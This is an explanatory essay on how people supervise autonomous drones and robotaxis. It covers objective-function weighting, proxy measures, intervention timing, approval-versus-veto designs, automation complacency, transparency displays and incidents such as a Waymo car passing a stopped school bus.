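In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested whether operators benefit from changing the formula themselves. Thirty students and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each supervised a simulated team of three search vehicles and an armed aircraft. They looked for moving targets, identified them and approved any weapon launch. They could create tasks but not assign them to a particular vehicle.

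The vehicles divided the work by auction. Each one bid on the tasks that would most improve the score of its own plan. Neighbouring vehicles exchanged bids, the highest bidder took the task, and the rounds continued until no two vehicles claimed the same task. If a new plan scored at least 5 per cent better than the current one, the software alerted the operator, who could accept it or try a change first.

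The objective could include five items: covering new ground, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking known targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Ten operators worked with a fixed formula, ten could choose one item at a time as the top priority, and ten could tick any combination. A chosen item had a weight of 1 and the others 0.05, except that destroying targets had a weight of zero unless the operator chose it. Everyone completed two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders and one with new orders every five minutes.

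The three groups did not differ significantly in the overall area they searched or the number of targets they found, tracked and destroyed. With ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. People who could choose several objectives showed better situation awareness. They updated the labels of unknown targets more accurately than people with the fixed formula, and answered questions about the mission more accurately than people who could choose only one objective. Their advantage over the fixed-formula group on those questions was not quite statistically significant.

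They also changed the objective less often, an average of 12.4 times per mission compared with 28.3 in the one-choice group. The "fewer interventions" in Clare and colleagues' summary refers to this difference between two adjustable systems. People with the fixed formula could not change the objective.

The one-choice design had an advantage when the orders had a single clear priority. Its users found more new targets than either of the other groups in the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when finding them came first. But three of its ten users destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, and nobody else did. Clare and colleagues suspect that constant switching made mistakes more likely. If all thirty people had been equally likely to make this mistake, all three would have ended up in the same group about one time in eleven, so chance could also explain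 the result.

Two safeguards should have prevented those launches. The planner could not schedule an attack unless the operator had selected that objective, and the operator then had to approve the launch. Both safeguards depended on the same person remembering the same order. A check against the written order, by software or by a second person, would have been more independent.

People who could choose several objectives rated their own performance and confidence highest, but their missions went no better and they were not significantly more satisfied with the plans. One of them wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." People can evidently adjust a formula without understanding the plan it produces.

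### How a small change in weights reverses the mission

Suppose the software proposes two plans for the forest. Plan A covers 90 per cent of the ground and visits each hot spot once. Plan B covers 60 per cent and visits each hot spot three times. If w is the weight of coverage, a simple objective function is

score = w × coverage + (1 − w) × visits / 3

| Weight of coverage | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
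|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 | B |
| 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | About equal |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.70 | A |

The scores are equal when 0.3w = ⅔(1 − w), which gives w ≈ 0.69, so coverage counts about 2.2 times as much as visits. An operator who says coverage matters "twice as much" will get plan B, while "two and a half times as much" will produce plan A. Few people could say which they meant, but the choice affects a third of the forest's area.

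The choice also depends on how visits are scaled. If the designer divides them by five instead of three, because five is the most any plan could include, the plans score equally at a weight of 0.57. At the operator's unchanged setting of 0.6, the software would then choose A instead of B. Tick boxes like those at MIT avoid precise numbers but only hide the difficulty, since ticking coverage alone would produce plan A and ticking both would produce plan B.

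A weighted sum can also rule out a sensible compromise. Plan C covers 70 per cent of the forest and visits each hot spot twice. At every possible weight, either A or B scores higher, so no adjustment will select C. An operator who wants at least two visits and then as much coverage as possible should make two visits a requirement. That rules out A and leaves C ahead of B because it covers more of the forest.

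A better question may spare the operator the weights altogether. Suppose one look finds a person 60 per cent of the time, and that repeated looks are independent. Three visits to a hot spot would then find someone there 94 per cent of the time. If h is the chance that the missing person is at a hot spot, the chances of finding the person are

plan A: 0.60h + 0.90 × 0.60 × (1 − h)

plan B: 0.94h + 0.60 × 0.60 × (1 − h)

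Plan B is better if h is above about 35 per cent. If the repeated looks are not independent and three of them succeed only 80 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to 47 per cent. These numbers are uncertain too, but a rescuer can discuss where lost people tend to go, whereas nobody knows from experience what a coverage weight of 0.69 means. Software can help by showing the plans side by side and warning the operator when a small change would reverse the choice.

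### Orders in plain language

In January 2026 the Pentagon began a competition worth up to $100 million for software that would let people give such orders in ordinary words. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), describes a software layer that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026), the Pentagon wants any service member to be able to use it without the special training that remote pilots need.

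ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* quotes a general who wants commanders to state their desired effects, limits, timing and priorities. A complete delegation would also include the authority to replan and the conditions for reporting back. In the orchestrator competition, the software has to work with different types of vehicles, and evaluators test whether it reduces the operator's workload.

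Some entries use language models for part of this work. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) cites people familiar with the competition who said that OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions and would not operate the drones or choose targets. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials also want to restrict generative AI to translation.

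The restriction is sensible, but translation is still an important role. If a model turns "check the streams, then the ridge" into two tasks of equal priority, the drones may run out of daylight before they finish the streams, even though the flight software followed its instructions perfectly.

If an operator says, "Search the whole valley by dark and keep two drones in reserve," a cautious design would put several steps between that order and the flight.

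1. The language model fills in a form with fixed fields for the area, deadline, number of drones, limits and other parts of the order. If the order doesn't mention something, the field stays empty and the software asks about it.
2. Ordinary software checks the form. The valley covers 20 square kilometres, and a drone that films a 60-metre strip at ten metres per second covers 2.16 square kilometres an hour. Ten drones need 56 minutes and twelve need 46. If it will be dark in 50 minutes, the operator has to give up either the reserve or part of the valley.
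3. A simulation flies the plan and looks for problems that the simple check misses, such as six drones returning for new batteries at the same time.
4. The system reads the plan back in words and shows it on a map, and the operator approves or corrects it.
5. The drones receive the approved form. The language model cannot send them anything else.

The U.S. Navy's *Navy Successfully Demonstrates Swarm Mission Planning Tech* (2025) describes software for a similar simulation, which compares combinations of drones, sensors and arrangements against a mission's goals. Simulation cannot find every mistake. If the map lacks a power line, a planned route that crosses the line will still appear clear in the simulation.

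The read-back has to come from the completed form. If the language model rephrases the operator's words instead, the summary will sound right even when the form contains the wrong valley. The read-back should also mention what the order left out, such as "no limit on flying height".

How often these systems misunderstand an order is the most important missing figure. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon plans to publish the competition's results once it ends. Until then, a calculation with invented rates can at least show which figures matter. Suppose a model misinterprets 5 per cent of orders, the automatic checks catch half of the errors, and the operator notices 80 per cent of the rest during the read-back:

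0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 per cent of orders

Over a search with 20 orders, the chance that at least one wrong order reaches the drones is about 10 per cent. Without any checks it would be 64 per cent. If a busy operator approves almost everything and notices only 20 per cent of the remaining errors, the chance is 33 per cent. The model's error rate is the same in all three cases, so a company that reports only this rate would leave out much of what determines the risk.

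Errors also differ in their consequences and in how easy they are to detect. The automatic checks will catch a deadline that has already passed, but not a plausible plan that searches the neighbouring valley instead of the intended one. A useful test would therefore count wrong places, missing limits and invented instructions separately. It would also include operators who are tired or busy with other work.

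### When the machines pursue the wrong objective

Translating an order perfectly doesn't help if the order itself is wrong, and one common mistake is to omit a limit. For example, an operator might ask for the fastest possible search and forget the rescue helicopter, so the planner sends drones across its flight path. Wording orders more carefully doesn't reliably prevent this, because people forget the same things again under pressure. Limits that always apply should be part of every mission by default, and removing one should take a deliberate step.

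These limits should be firm rules instead of low weights. In the MIT experiment, a weight of 0.05 for destroying targets would still have given the planner a small reward for scheduling an attack, so Clare and colleagues set it to zero. Even zero may not be enough when the planner has to avoid something altogether, because a zero weight adds no penalty. A planner with no penalty for crossing the helicopter's path will do so whenever this saves a few seconds.

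Another mistake is to choose a proxy, a measure that stands in for the result the operator wants. "Area filmed" is a proxy for finding people. If the drones climb from 60 to 120 metres, each one films a strip twice as wide and the search takes about half as long. But a person who was 18 pixels long in the thermal image is now only nine pixels long and much easier to miss, so the search has become worse even though the planner's score has improved.

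The simulated vehicles at MIT also followed their objective literally. When an operator made covering new ground the only priority, the vehicles skipped the operator's own search tasks and stopped tracking targets they had already found. The designers intended this, but it would surprise an operator who expected the vehicles to keep tracking known targets while covering new ground.

A more precise measure, such as area filmed at ten centimetres per pixel or better, fixes the problem of height but not the next problem, which might be smoke. The operator also needs a second measure that the planner does not try to maximise, such as the number of heated dummies under the trees that the search finds. If coverage rises but the number of dummies found does not, coverage is no longer a reliable proxy.

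People's goals are sometimes hard to put into a formula. Clare and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which six people planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft, with instructions that emphasised reaching valuable targets quickly. By that standard, people made the best plans when they could not change the formula. But participants later explained that they had also considered risk and distance. So whether being able to change the formula made their plans worse or better depends on whether the instructions or their own judgement described the real objective.

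An objective that is right at first can also become outdated. Suppose the drones search a square kilometre centred on a hiker's last phone signal. A hiker who walks away at one metre per second can leave that square in just over eight minutes. Even if the planner updates the drones' routes every few seconds, they will keep searching the same square, because the planner doesn't update the objective.

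The remedy is to record the assumption behind an objective and give the objective an expiry time. This order could expire after eight minutes, or when someone reports a new position, so that the operator does not have to notice in time that the plan needs stopping. The order should also specify what happens when it expires. Landing all the drones would waste daylight, so they might keep searching while the software asks the operator to confirm or change the area.

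Regular reminders may also help operators. At MIT, people found 11 per cent more targets in the mission with new orders every five minutes than in the one with constant orders. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from the content of the new orders or from being reminded of the mission's purpose. Reminders also take up attention. If twelve drones had separate objectives and each needed a ten-second confirmation every eight minutes, the operator would spend a quarter of the time confirming them, compared with about 2 per cent for one shared objective.

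## Intervening in time, and when either side is wrong

An operator who realises that a drone is pursuing the wrong objective can prevent harm only if the correction takes effect before the harm would occur. The operator can also be the one who is mistaken.

### The steps of an intervention

Suppose drone eight is searching its strip at ten metres per second, and an unmapped power line crosses the strip 400 metres ahead. The drone's obstacle sensor cannot detect the thin wires, but its camera shows the pylons. The drone will reach the line in 40 seconds.

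| Step | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The operator, who is studying drone three's pictures, looks at drone eight's and sees a pylon | 15 s |
| Understand | The operator works out that the wires cross the strip at the drone's height | 8 s |
| Decide | The operator chooses to make the drone climb | 4 s |
| Transmit | The picture takes half a second to arrive, and so does the command | 1 s |
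| Take effect | The drone climbs 15 metres at three metres per second | 5 s |
| Total | | 33 s |

This leaves seven seconds to spare. If the operator spends another ten seconds on drone three first, drone eight flies into the wires.

Halving the network delay would save half a second, while an alarm that cut detection to three seconds would save twelve. The alarm also helps because detection time varies more than the time taken by the other steps. Those steps take 18 seconds in total, which leaves 22 for noticing the pylon. If the operator looks at drone eight at random moments, on average every 15 seconds, the chance of not looking within 22 seconds is e^(−22/15), so 23 per cent of interventions would come too late, even though the average one is seven seconds early. If an alarm reduces the average detection time to three seconds and the times vary in the same way, the chance of being too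 late falls below one in a thousand.

### Approval, veto or automatic action

Let R be the time the operator needs for the first four steps, E the time the action takes to have an effect, and T the time before harm. The operator can intervene in time only if

R + E ≤ T

In the example, 28 + 5 is less than 40. Now suppose the drone recognises the pylons itself, proposes to climb and gives the operator a limited time for a veto. The operator needs at least R seconds to respond, and the climb has to start at least E seconds before the drone reaches the wires:

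R ≤ veto window ≤ T − E

Any window between 28 and 35 seconds meets both conditions, so the 30 seconds that Cummings and Mitchell gave their participants would be enough. But if the drone recognises the pylons only 20 seconds before it reaches the line, it has to start climbing within 15 seconds, which is too short a window for the operator. Approval would also come too late, so the drone has to climb by itself.

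At the other extreme, waiting does no harm. A drone hovering near a casualty can propose to drop an emergency pack and wait for approval as long as its battery allows.

In between, the operator can usually respond in time but sometimes won't. The choice then depends on what should happen if nobody answers. Let p be the chance that the machine's proposal is wrong, A the cost of carrying out a wrong proposal, and N the cost of not carrying out a correct one. When the operator doesn't answer, approval costs (1 − p)N on average and a veto costs pA. A veto is therefore better if

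pA < (1 − p)N

Suppose a drone proposes to fly home because its battery is low. The proposal is wrong 5 per cent of the time, an unnecessary return wastes 10 minutes of searching, and a crash loses 600. If nobody answers, flying home loses an average of 0.5 minutes (5 per cent of 10) and staying out loses 570 (95 per cent of 600), so the drone should go home unless the operator objects. For the emergency pack, suppose 10 per cent of proposals to drop it are wrong, the incident commander considers a dangerous drop as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, and a missed drop loses 10. If nobody answers, dropping the pack loses an average of 100 minutes and holding it loses 9, so the drone should wait for approval. The operator's speed is not in the formula because it affects only how often nobody answers in time. The formula assumes that people check proposals equally well under both designs, which may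 not be true.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge draws similar distinctions for industrial plants. She recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. A person can shut down a process manually if it can run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. A failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues, they should not build the plant.

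An automatic response can deal with the immediate danger and leave the rest to a person. If drone eight stopped 50 metres short of the pylons and requested instructions, the operator would have as long as its battery lasted to answer, instead of seconds. A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows a similar division of work. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Those two tasks could wait for the agent, but emergency braking could not, because a car at that speed covers about 250 metres in 33 seconds.

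### Why monitoring gets harder as automation improves

Bainbridge's central irony is that a more advanced control system can make the human operator's contribution more crucial. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, including taking over when something goes wrong. But people who have only been monitoring a process are badly prepared to take over, a problem researchers call the out-of-the-loop effect.

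Manual skill fades without practice. An operator who used to fly drones by hand but has spent a year watching them may overshoot when steering one away from a tree. They then have to judge whether a damaged motor or their own steering is making the drone wobble. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have their skills.

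Operators also need to understand the current state of the process, which takes time. Bainbridge reports that manual plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. In the power-line example, the operator has eight seconds to understand drone eight's situation.

Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, writes that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

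Automation can also hide a developing fault. If one of a drone's motors is wearing out, the flight software may give it more power to keep the drone level. The drone looks steady until the software can add no more. Bainbridge therefore recommends that software monitor unusual trends and that automatic systems fail obviously. In this case, the software should report the extra power long before the drone begins to tilt.

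Even an alert and skilled supervisor may be unable to check a machine's decisions. If a computer decides better than a person because it considers more information faster, the person cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. For example, a route planner for twelve drones can compare thousands of plans in the time an operator takes to read one.

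### A test of approval and veto

Complacency means checking automation less than its reliability justifies. *Teammates Instead of Tools* reports an experiment that measured what people corrected, as well as how they felt. The researchers analysed data from 41 people, more than half of them with no drone experience, who each supervised four simulated drones in four five-minute missions. The drones photographed soldiers, and the team had to label each one as an enemy, a friend or neutral. Each mission used a different division of work:

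- Manual: the drones took the pictures and the person chose the labels.
- Advice: the software also suggested a label.
- Consent: the software selected a label in advance, and the person confirmed or changed it.
- Veto: the software labelled the picture and filed it as solved, and the person could review it later.

The drones missed two targets in each mission, and in the last three conditions the software also mislabelled two of the 24 it found. Participants knew the software would be wrong about one time in ten.

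In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants correctly identified significantly more targets with consent or veto than with manual control or advice, and reported less stress and a lower workload. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on these measures. But participants corrected fewer of the software's wrong labels as its authority increased, and the fewest with a veto. With a veto, they also found fewer of the targets the drones had missed than in any other condition, including manual control.

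These last results are good evidence that similar overall scores can hide a difference in checking. They are weaker evidence of the size of that difference, because the researchers did not test it for statistical significance. The researchers also excluded six people with unusual trust ratings or unusual numbers of manually taken pictures, which may have removed some of the most and least complacent participants. The display may also explain part of the difference. With consent, every picture stayed on a list of urgent items until someone confirmed it, whereas with a veto, people had to look for the pictures in another tab.

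As a last step, participants had to choose a convoy route without enemies. Four of the 41 chose wrongly after the manual mission, none with advice, one with consent and two with a veto. These numbers are too small to rank the designs.

Because the missions lasted only five minutes, long-term boredom cannot explain why people checked less with a veto. The experiment also cannot show whether consent keeps people attentive for a whole shift. With one label in twelve wrong, participants had a good reason to look before they clicked. If only one in a thousand were wrong, they might get into the habit of confirming labels without looking.

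### Work that keeps people engaged

The usual reply to Bainbridge is that designers can keep supervisors involved. The consent condition supports this, since people caught more mistakes than they did with a veto, and did not report a higher workload. They also rated consent the most effective, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for both manual control and veto and 3.3 for advice. One participant disliked having the drone choose and preferred to confirm first. The paper also cites an earlier experiment by Ruff and colleagues (2002), in which performance improved most when the software required consent.

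Involvement alone is not enough, however. People were as busy with advice as with manual control, because they still had to examine every picture and choose every label. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse. Operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. A useful design has to take over some of the work and leave people a judgement they can make well.

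Practice can preserve skills that daily work no longer uses. Bainbridge suggests having operators control the system by hand for a short period each shift, or practice in a simulator where that is impractical. In the forest, operators could take turns flying one drone by hand over ground that the other drones have already searched. Simulator training should teach general ways of finding faults, because operators can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least experience of dealing with problems.

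Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to create extra faults to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. The heated dummies that organisers can place under trees avoid this problem, because they give the operator something real to find without making the software less reliable.

People may seek involvement that nobody planned for them. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. A manager may see this as misconduct, but it also gave the operators practice. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge's paper, calls human variability "an indispensable asset" without which few common human-factors solutions would work. A search operator who looks at drone five for no stated reason departs from an efficient routine, but may find the ash on its lens. It is difficult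 to allow such departures without also letting someone switch off a necessary safeguard.

### Displays that explain what the machine is doing

A supervisor can understand a problem faster if the machine's display explains it. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed a model for such displays, called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, or SAT. It has three levels, which roughly follow the three levels of situation awareness:

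1. What the machine is doing: "Drone nine is leaving its strip and flying to the landing site."
2. Why: "Its battery is draining faster than planned."
3. What it expects: "It will land in four minutes with 6 per cent left. The strip will remain unfinished."

The third level can also show uncertainty, such as a one in five chance that the drone will have to land early.

Mercado and colleagues tested the idea in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, each working with three levels of transparency, while a software assistant recommended a first and a second choice of plan for every mission. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which reports two studies of displays based on the SAT model, found that more transparency can improve performance and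 help people match their trust to the software's reliability, without necessarily increasing workload. Trust increased with transparency, but did not increase further when the display also showed uncertainty.

That last result doesn't count against showing uncertainty, because an operator should trust a doubtful plan less. A display that raised trust in every plan would be dangerous. If seven of ten recommended plans are good, an operator who accepts all of them is right 70 per cent of the time, and a persuasive display could keep the operator at that rate. A fair test must measure separately how often people accept good plans and how often they reject bad ones.

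Explanations also take time to read. If the operator in the power-line example spent eight seconds reading why drone eight was flying straight ahead, they would use up the seven seconds they had to spare. For an urgent problem, the display should start with what will happen and by when, and give the reasons later.

Bainbridge also points out that if people are to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed people can follow, even where another method would be more efficient. The most efficient plan for twelve drones might change their routes every two seconds, but nobody could supervise it. A planner that changes routes once a minute may be the better choice, even if the drones search slightly less ground.

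### NASA's wildfire simulation

An assistant can also watch for problems and recommend a response. Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested one at NASA in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*. Ten certified drone pilots each managed four simulated drones that mapped a wildfire and the firebreaks bulldozers were making. They flew two missions of about 15 minutes with the assistant and two without. The missions involved either one drone's battery draining unusually fast or weather that reduced visibility for all four drones.

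The assistant scored the risk to the mission from 0 to 100 and sent a message when the score changed. At 50, the assistant recommended a play, such as sending a drone back to base, and selected the affected drones. Pilots could type "why" to get the reasons, and they made the final decision.

Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant difference in objective performance, or in ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust. The average scores were very close:

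| Average rating | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| Situation awareness, out of 46 | 27.3 | 27.4 |
| Trust, out of 5 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

The pilots nevertheless preferred having the assistant. They rated whether the control station gave them enough awareness to deal with unplanned events at an average of 4.7 out of 5 with the assistant and 4.0 without it. This was the only significant difference. All ten considered the displayed information sufficient with the assistant, compared with seven without it, and nine strongly agreed that the assistant was useful.

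The pilots' recorded actions suggest a larger effect. Without the assistant, only two of the ten responded to the failing battery and five to the bad weather. With it, all ten responded to both. The paper gives no statistical test of these counts, but a simple one is possible because every pilot flew both with and without the assistant. Eight pilots responded to the battery problem only when they had the assistant. If the assistant made no difference, the chance of all eight differing in the same direction would be less than one in a hundred. For the weather, where five pilots responded only with the assistant, the chance would be about one in sixteen.

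Pilots also responded faster with the assistant. In the bad weather, they took an average of 34 seconds to order a play with it and 67 seconds without it. The 67-second average excludes the five who never responded. Most of the time saved was in noticing and understanding the problem, before they opened a play.

The self-ratings probably missed this difference because people cannot rate their awareness of something they have not noticed. A pilot who overlooks a failing battery may find the mission quiet and report low workload and good awareness. Later trials should therefore measure whether and when people act.

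The results are weaker evidence about a real assistant, because the researchers had scripted this one's messages to fit the two problems. It never overlooked a problem or recommended a bad play. Nine of the ten pilots followed its recommendations in both missions, and the tenth acted before receiving one, but the study did not test how many would have followed a wrong recommendation.

### Help that adapts to workload

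Bainbridge lists several ways computers could support operators, including helping when the workload is high. An adaptive system measures the operator's workload and takes over routine tasks when the workload passes a threshold. In the forest, the software might start approving swaps between drones while the operator talks to a rescue team, then hand the job back.

Measuring workload takes time, however. Suppose an operator who was busy 40 per cent of the time becomes busy all the time, and the software averages workload over the last 60 seconds. The average reaches a threshold of 80 per cent after 40 seconds, when drone eight is already at the power line. Averaging over a shorter period gives a faster response but also makes the software react to brief peaks.

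When software takes over tasks from an overloaded operator, the operator's measured workload falls. With a single workload threshold, the software would soon return the tasks, overload the operator again and take them back. Using two thresholds reduces this problem. For example, the software could take over at 80 per cent and return the tasks only below 50 per cent, at a natural break in the work. The operator also always has to see who is responsible for which task, or each side may assume that the other is watching.

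A more basic objection is that adaptive software would gain authority when its supervisor is least able to check it. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites research in which people under high workload relied more on automation even when they did not trust it. The software should therefore take over only tasks it can do safely without review. The number of unanswered requests may also be a better trigger for the takeover than the operator's pulse, because the software can count them immediately and predict a rush.

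### A wrong answer about a school bus

The designs so far protect people from a mistaken machine. Sometimes the machine has stopped correctly and a person tells it to continue.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report on case HWY26FH007, describes such a mistake in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. Just before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

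The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated pictures and whether the agent had a US driving licence. The longer delay to Waymo's overseas centres cannot explain the error, because the agent was in Michigan. The agent may have misread the picture, misunderstood the question or answered out of habit. Each of these would need a different remedy, so blaming training alone would be premature.

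Whatever the cause, one word outweighed the reason the car had stopped. Suppose its software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90 per cent, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%

These figures are invented, but they show why even a reliable agent's answer may not justify driving on. Waiting takes perhaps a minute, while passing the bus could kill a child. A second agent who independently answered "No" would reduce the chance to 0.4 per cent, but two agents looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake.

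#### The software's own mistakes

Giving the software the final say would not have solved Waymo's problem with school buses either. A month before the incident, the company had filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covering 3,067 vehicles, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. After an update, the software could classify a car yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive the car on to get it out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to this behaviour, and replaced the software in November 2025.

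Koopman disputes this explanation in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He writes that in many of the videos the cars do not visibly stop or even slow down, and that in at least one case the car stopped only when it was almost past the bus. He also points out that a bus with its signals on will not move until they are off, so a car has no reason to clear the bus's path.

The regulator has since begun to examine whether the update worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. The Austin incident shows one way violations could continue after a software fix, because the car drove on after a person gave it a wrong answer. It is unknown how many of the other incidents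 involved remote agents.

### Machines that refuse unsafe advice

The check that lets a robotaxi reject an agent's suggestion works well for advice about actions. If an agent draws a path through a parked van, the car can compare the path with what its sensors detect and refuse.

Advice about facts is harder to check. The Austin agent did not propose a path, but the agent's answer removed the car's reason for waiting. Even a rule against passing school buses would not apply if the software accepted the answer that there was no school bus with active signals.

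One remedy is to let the car move only if the software and the agent both judge that it may. If the software misses 1 per cent of active school buses, agents miss 2 per cent, and their errors are independent, both miss the same bus one time in 5,000, compared with one time in 50 if the agent alone decides. However, the car also waits unnecessarily more often. If the software and the agent each wrongly report an active bus 3 per cent of the time, the car waits unnecessarily in about 6 per cent of cases.

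Requiring agreement every time would defeat the purpose of consulting an agent, because a car often sends a question when its software cannot decide. Under a more practical rule, the car would accept any answer that makes it more cautious. It would accept one that makes it less cautious only if its recent sensor data contain no strong evidence against that answer, such as a flashing red light. Otherwise, the software should show the agent that evidence ("stop arm detected two seconds ago") and ask again, or send the question to a second agent.

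The machine should not always override the human in such a disagreement. An agent may have heard from the fire service that a road is closed, or that a crowd is about to enter it, when the car's sensors still show an empty street. If the agent orders the car to turn back, it should do so without waiting for its sensors to confirm the reason. But even an order to stop can be wrong. If an operator tells a drone to land at once and its camera shows firefighters below, the drone should move to clear ground first and report why it has not landed yet.

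### Lost links and the danger of stopping

When the link fails, the machine has to choose a safe state without advice. Several companies' robotaxis typically pull over, but Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can reach the roadside without an agent's help. If a car has requested help getting around a blocked junction, the blockage may also stop it from reaching the kerb.

A drone that loses contact has more options, and each can be the wrong one.

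| Response | When it makes sense | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | The gap is likely to be short | The battery is low, or another aircraft is approaching |
| Climb | A ridge is blocking the radio signal | A helicopter is flying above |
| Return to base | The drone knows a clear route | A straight line home crosses the fire |
| Land immediately | The ground below is flat and empty | There are people, water or flames below |
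| Continue the mission | The order is still valid | The area is no longer safe, and the operator cannot tell the drone |

A sensible procedure combines several of these. The drone might first hover for 20 seconds, so that a brief loss of signal in a valley doesn't end the search. It might then climb to look for a signal, and finally fly home the way it came. The battery limits how long it can try. If the drone has nine minutes of flight left, needs four to get home and must keep two in reserve, it has to start back within three minutes.

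Regaining contact can also be dangerous. Suppose the operator sent "fly 200 metres north" just before the gap, and the drone receives it two minutes later in a different place, where flying north would take it into a cliff. Every command should therefore carry an expiry time. Before the operator sends a new command, the display should also show what the drone did during the gap.

How safe it is to stop a machine depends on where it stops. Bainbridge gives an aircraft in the air as an example of a process that nobody can simply shut down, so someone or something must stabilise it. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover. A car that stops on a railway crossing puts its passengers in danger, and one that stops in a traffic lane can endanger people elsewhere, as when stalled robotaxis delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout.

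The machine therefore has to identify its next safe state before it needs one. A car should enter a junction only if it can clear the far side without help, and a drone should enter a gorge only if it can find its way out without a link. This rule may keep the drone out of the gorge where the missing person is lying. The incident commander can decide that searching there is worth the possible loss of a drone, but should do so before the drone flies in, while it can still receive the order.

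## Combining the roles in one person or one crew

An operator deciding whether a drone may enter a gorge is often also judging pictures, answering requests from other drones and keeping a search line in formation. One person can fill any one of the four roles for some number of machines. Filling several is harder because the operator must divide attention among them, and because a command given in one role changes the situation in another.

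### Six pairs of roles

Remote sensing conflicts with fleet oversight because an operator who studies one image closely cannot watch the other machines. Suppose the operator spends 90 seconds on a warm patch below drone seven. During that time, drone four needs a landing site within a minute, but the operator doesn't respond and the drone comes down in smouldering undergrowth. This conflict has the best experimental support of the six. In the Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon experiments, people who both directed robots and searched their video did worse with twelve robots than with eight. Cummings and Mitchell's participants often failed to notice that one of only four aircraft was waiting.

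A swarm command treats drones as interchangeable, which they are not in remote sensing. If only drone seven can see under the burnt fir and the operator moves the whole group 200 metres east, drone seven leaves too and the search loses its only useful view. The group's outline on the map doesn't show the loss. Experiments support part of this. Abstract displays worked well for tasks involving the whole group, but in Patel and colleagues' test a second object stayed where it was until a person reassigned individual robots. The claim that operators would lose an important view in the same way is an inference.

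Under objective delegation, the planner decides where the cameras go. If the objective rewards only covering new ground, the planner puts the operator's request for a second look at the warm patch last, because circling covers nothing new. When covering ground was the only priority, the simulated vehicles at MIT similarly skipped searches that operators had created. The experiment confirms that the software can hinder the person judging the pictures, but not that people miss more targets as a result.

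Swarm control and fleet oversight conflict when a group command reaches a machine that needs individual attention. For example, a drone with an overheating motor may be waiting for permission to land when the operator orders the group to spread out. If the new command cancels the request, the drone flies off with the rest. The operator can prevent this by selecting the healthy drones one by one, but then loses the advantage of a group command. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports that both commanders of a large swarm found such selection a burden, and one called it "not only tedious, but error prone". This evidence comes from the field experience of two people, not a controlled comparison.

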